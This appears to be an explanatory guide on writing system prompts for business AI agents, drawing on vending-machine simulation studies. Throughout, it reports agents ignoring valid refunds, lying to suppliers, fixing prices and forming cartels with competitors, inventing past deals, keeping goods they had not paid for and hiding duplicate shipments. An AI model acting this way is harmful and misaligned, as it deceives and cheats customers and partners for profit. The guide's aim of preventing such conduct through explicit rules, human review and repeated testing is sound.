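A prompt for a business agent should name the people whose interests count. In Horton and colleagues' simple dictator games, models almost perfectly followed one-sentence goals, including goals about total payoff or fairness. The Vending-Bench prompt mentions only the company's balance. In line with that goal, Opus 5 ignored refund requests because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. If customers matter to the company for their own sake, the prompt should include their interests in the goal. Telling an agent to be cooperative is not enough, since two sellers can cooperate at the buyers' expense.

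System prompts should name the specific acts they forbid, because the acts a model refuses on its own may not match the ones its operator wants to rule out. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, yet it lied and fixed prices. TechRepublic recommends banning false claims to business partners, price coordination, and refusal of valid refunds, and requiring human approval for large decisions that affect outsiders. A person has to actually review those decisions. In the Arena, agents could write to a management address, but every message got the same automated reply and nobody stepped in.

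The phrases "at any cost", "by any means" and "whatever it takes" are best left out of system prompts because they gain the developer little. An employer who writes "whatever it takes" usually means "work hard", and can write that instead. The evidence that these phrases cause misconduct is weak, because no published test has removed only such wording from a business prompt.

Calling an agent "rational" is no substitute for stating its goal. A developer may mean careful or consistent, but the model may associate the word with self-interest, as Gemma 3 did when it justified keeping the whole pot. Trait words are unreliable in general, and "selfish" even made some models cooperate more. If the agent should compare costs before it buys, the developer can write that in the prompt.

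Developers who repeat instructions during a long agent run should repeat the limits along with the goal. This is an inference from the trait-drift experiments, where reminders of a competitive role did harm and reminders of decent conduct helped.

The following pair of prompts is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. A developer might start with:

> You are a perfectly rational agent running a vending machine. Do whatever it takes to maximize profit.

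A revised version could read:

> You manage a vending machine for Harbor Snacks. Earn as much profit for the company this year as you can while treating customers and suppliers honestly. Compare at least three suppliers before a large order. You may keep our prices and plans private, but never invent a quote, a price or a past deal. Set prices on your own, and do not agree on prices, products or territories with competitors. Refund faulty items within two days. Report any goods or money we receive by mistake. These rules come before profit. Ask the manager and wait for an answer before you spend more than $300 or do anything that could harm someone in a way these rules don't cover.

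The rules address behavior that Andon Labs observed. Opus 5.5 invented past deals, Opus 5 proposed dividing up products with its competitors, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The developer should then run both versions with the model, tools and reasoning setting that the real agent will use. The reasoning setting matters because Opus 4.8 earned much more at a lower setting than at the maximum. A model upgrade can change conduct as much as a new prompt, so the developer should repeat the test after each upgrade. The developer would need more than 20 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cartels from 75% of runs to 33%. Running each prompt 22 times would cost about $4,600 at the $104 that Andon Labs paid for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol, or about $21,000 at Opus 5.5's $476. Shorter tests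 of single moments, such as a price negotiation or a refund request, would be cheaper and could come first.
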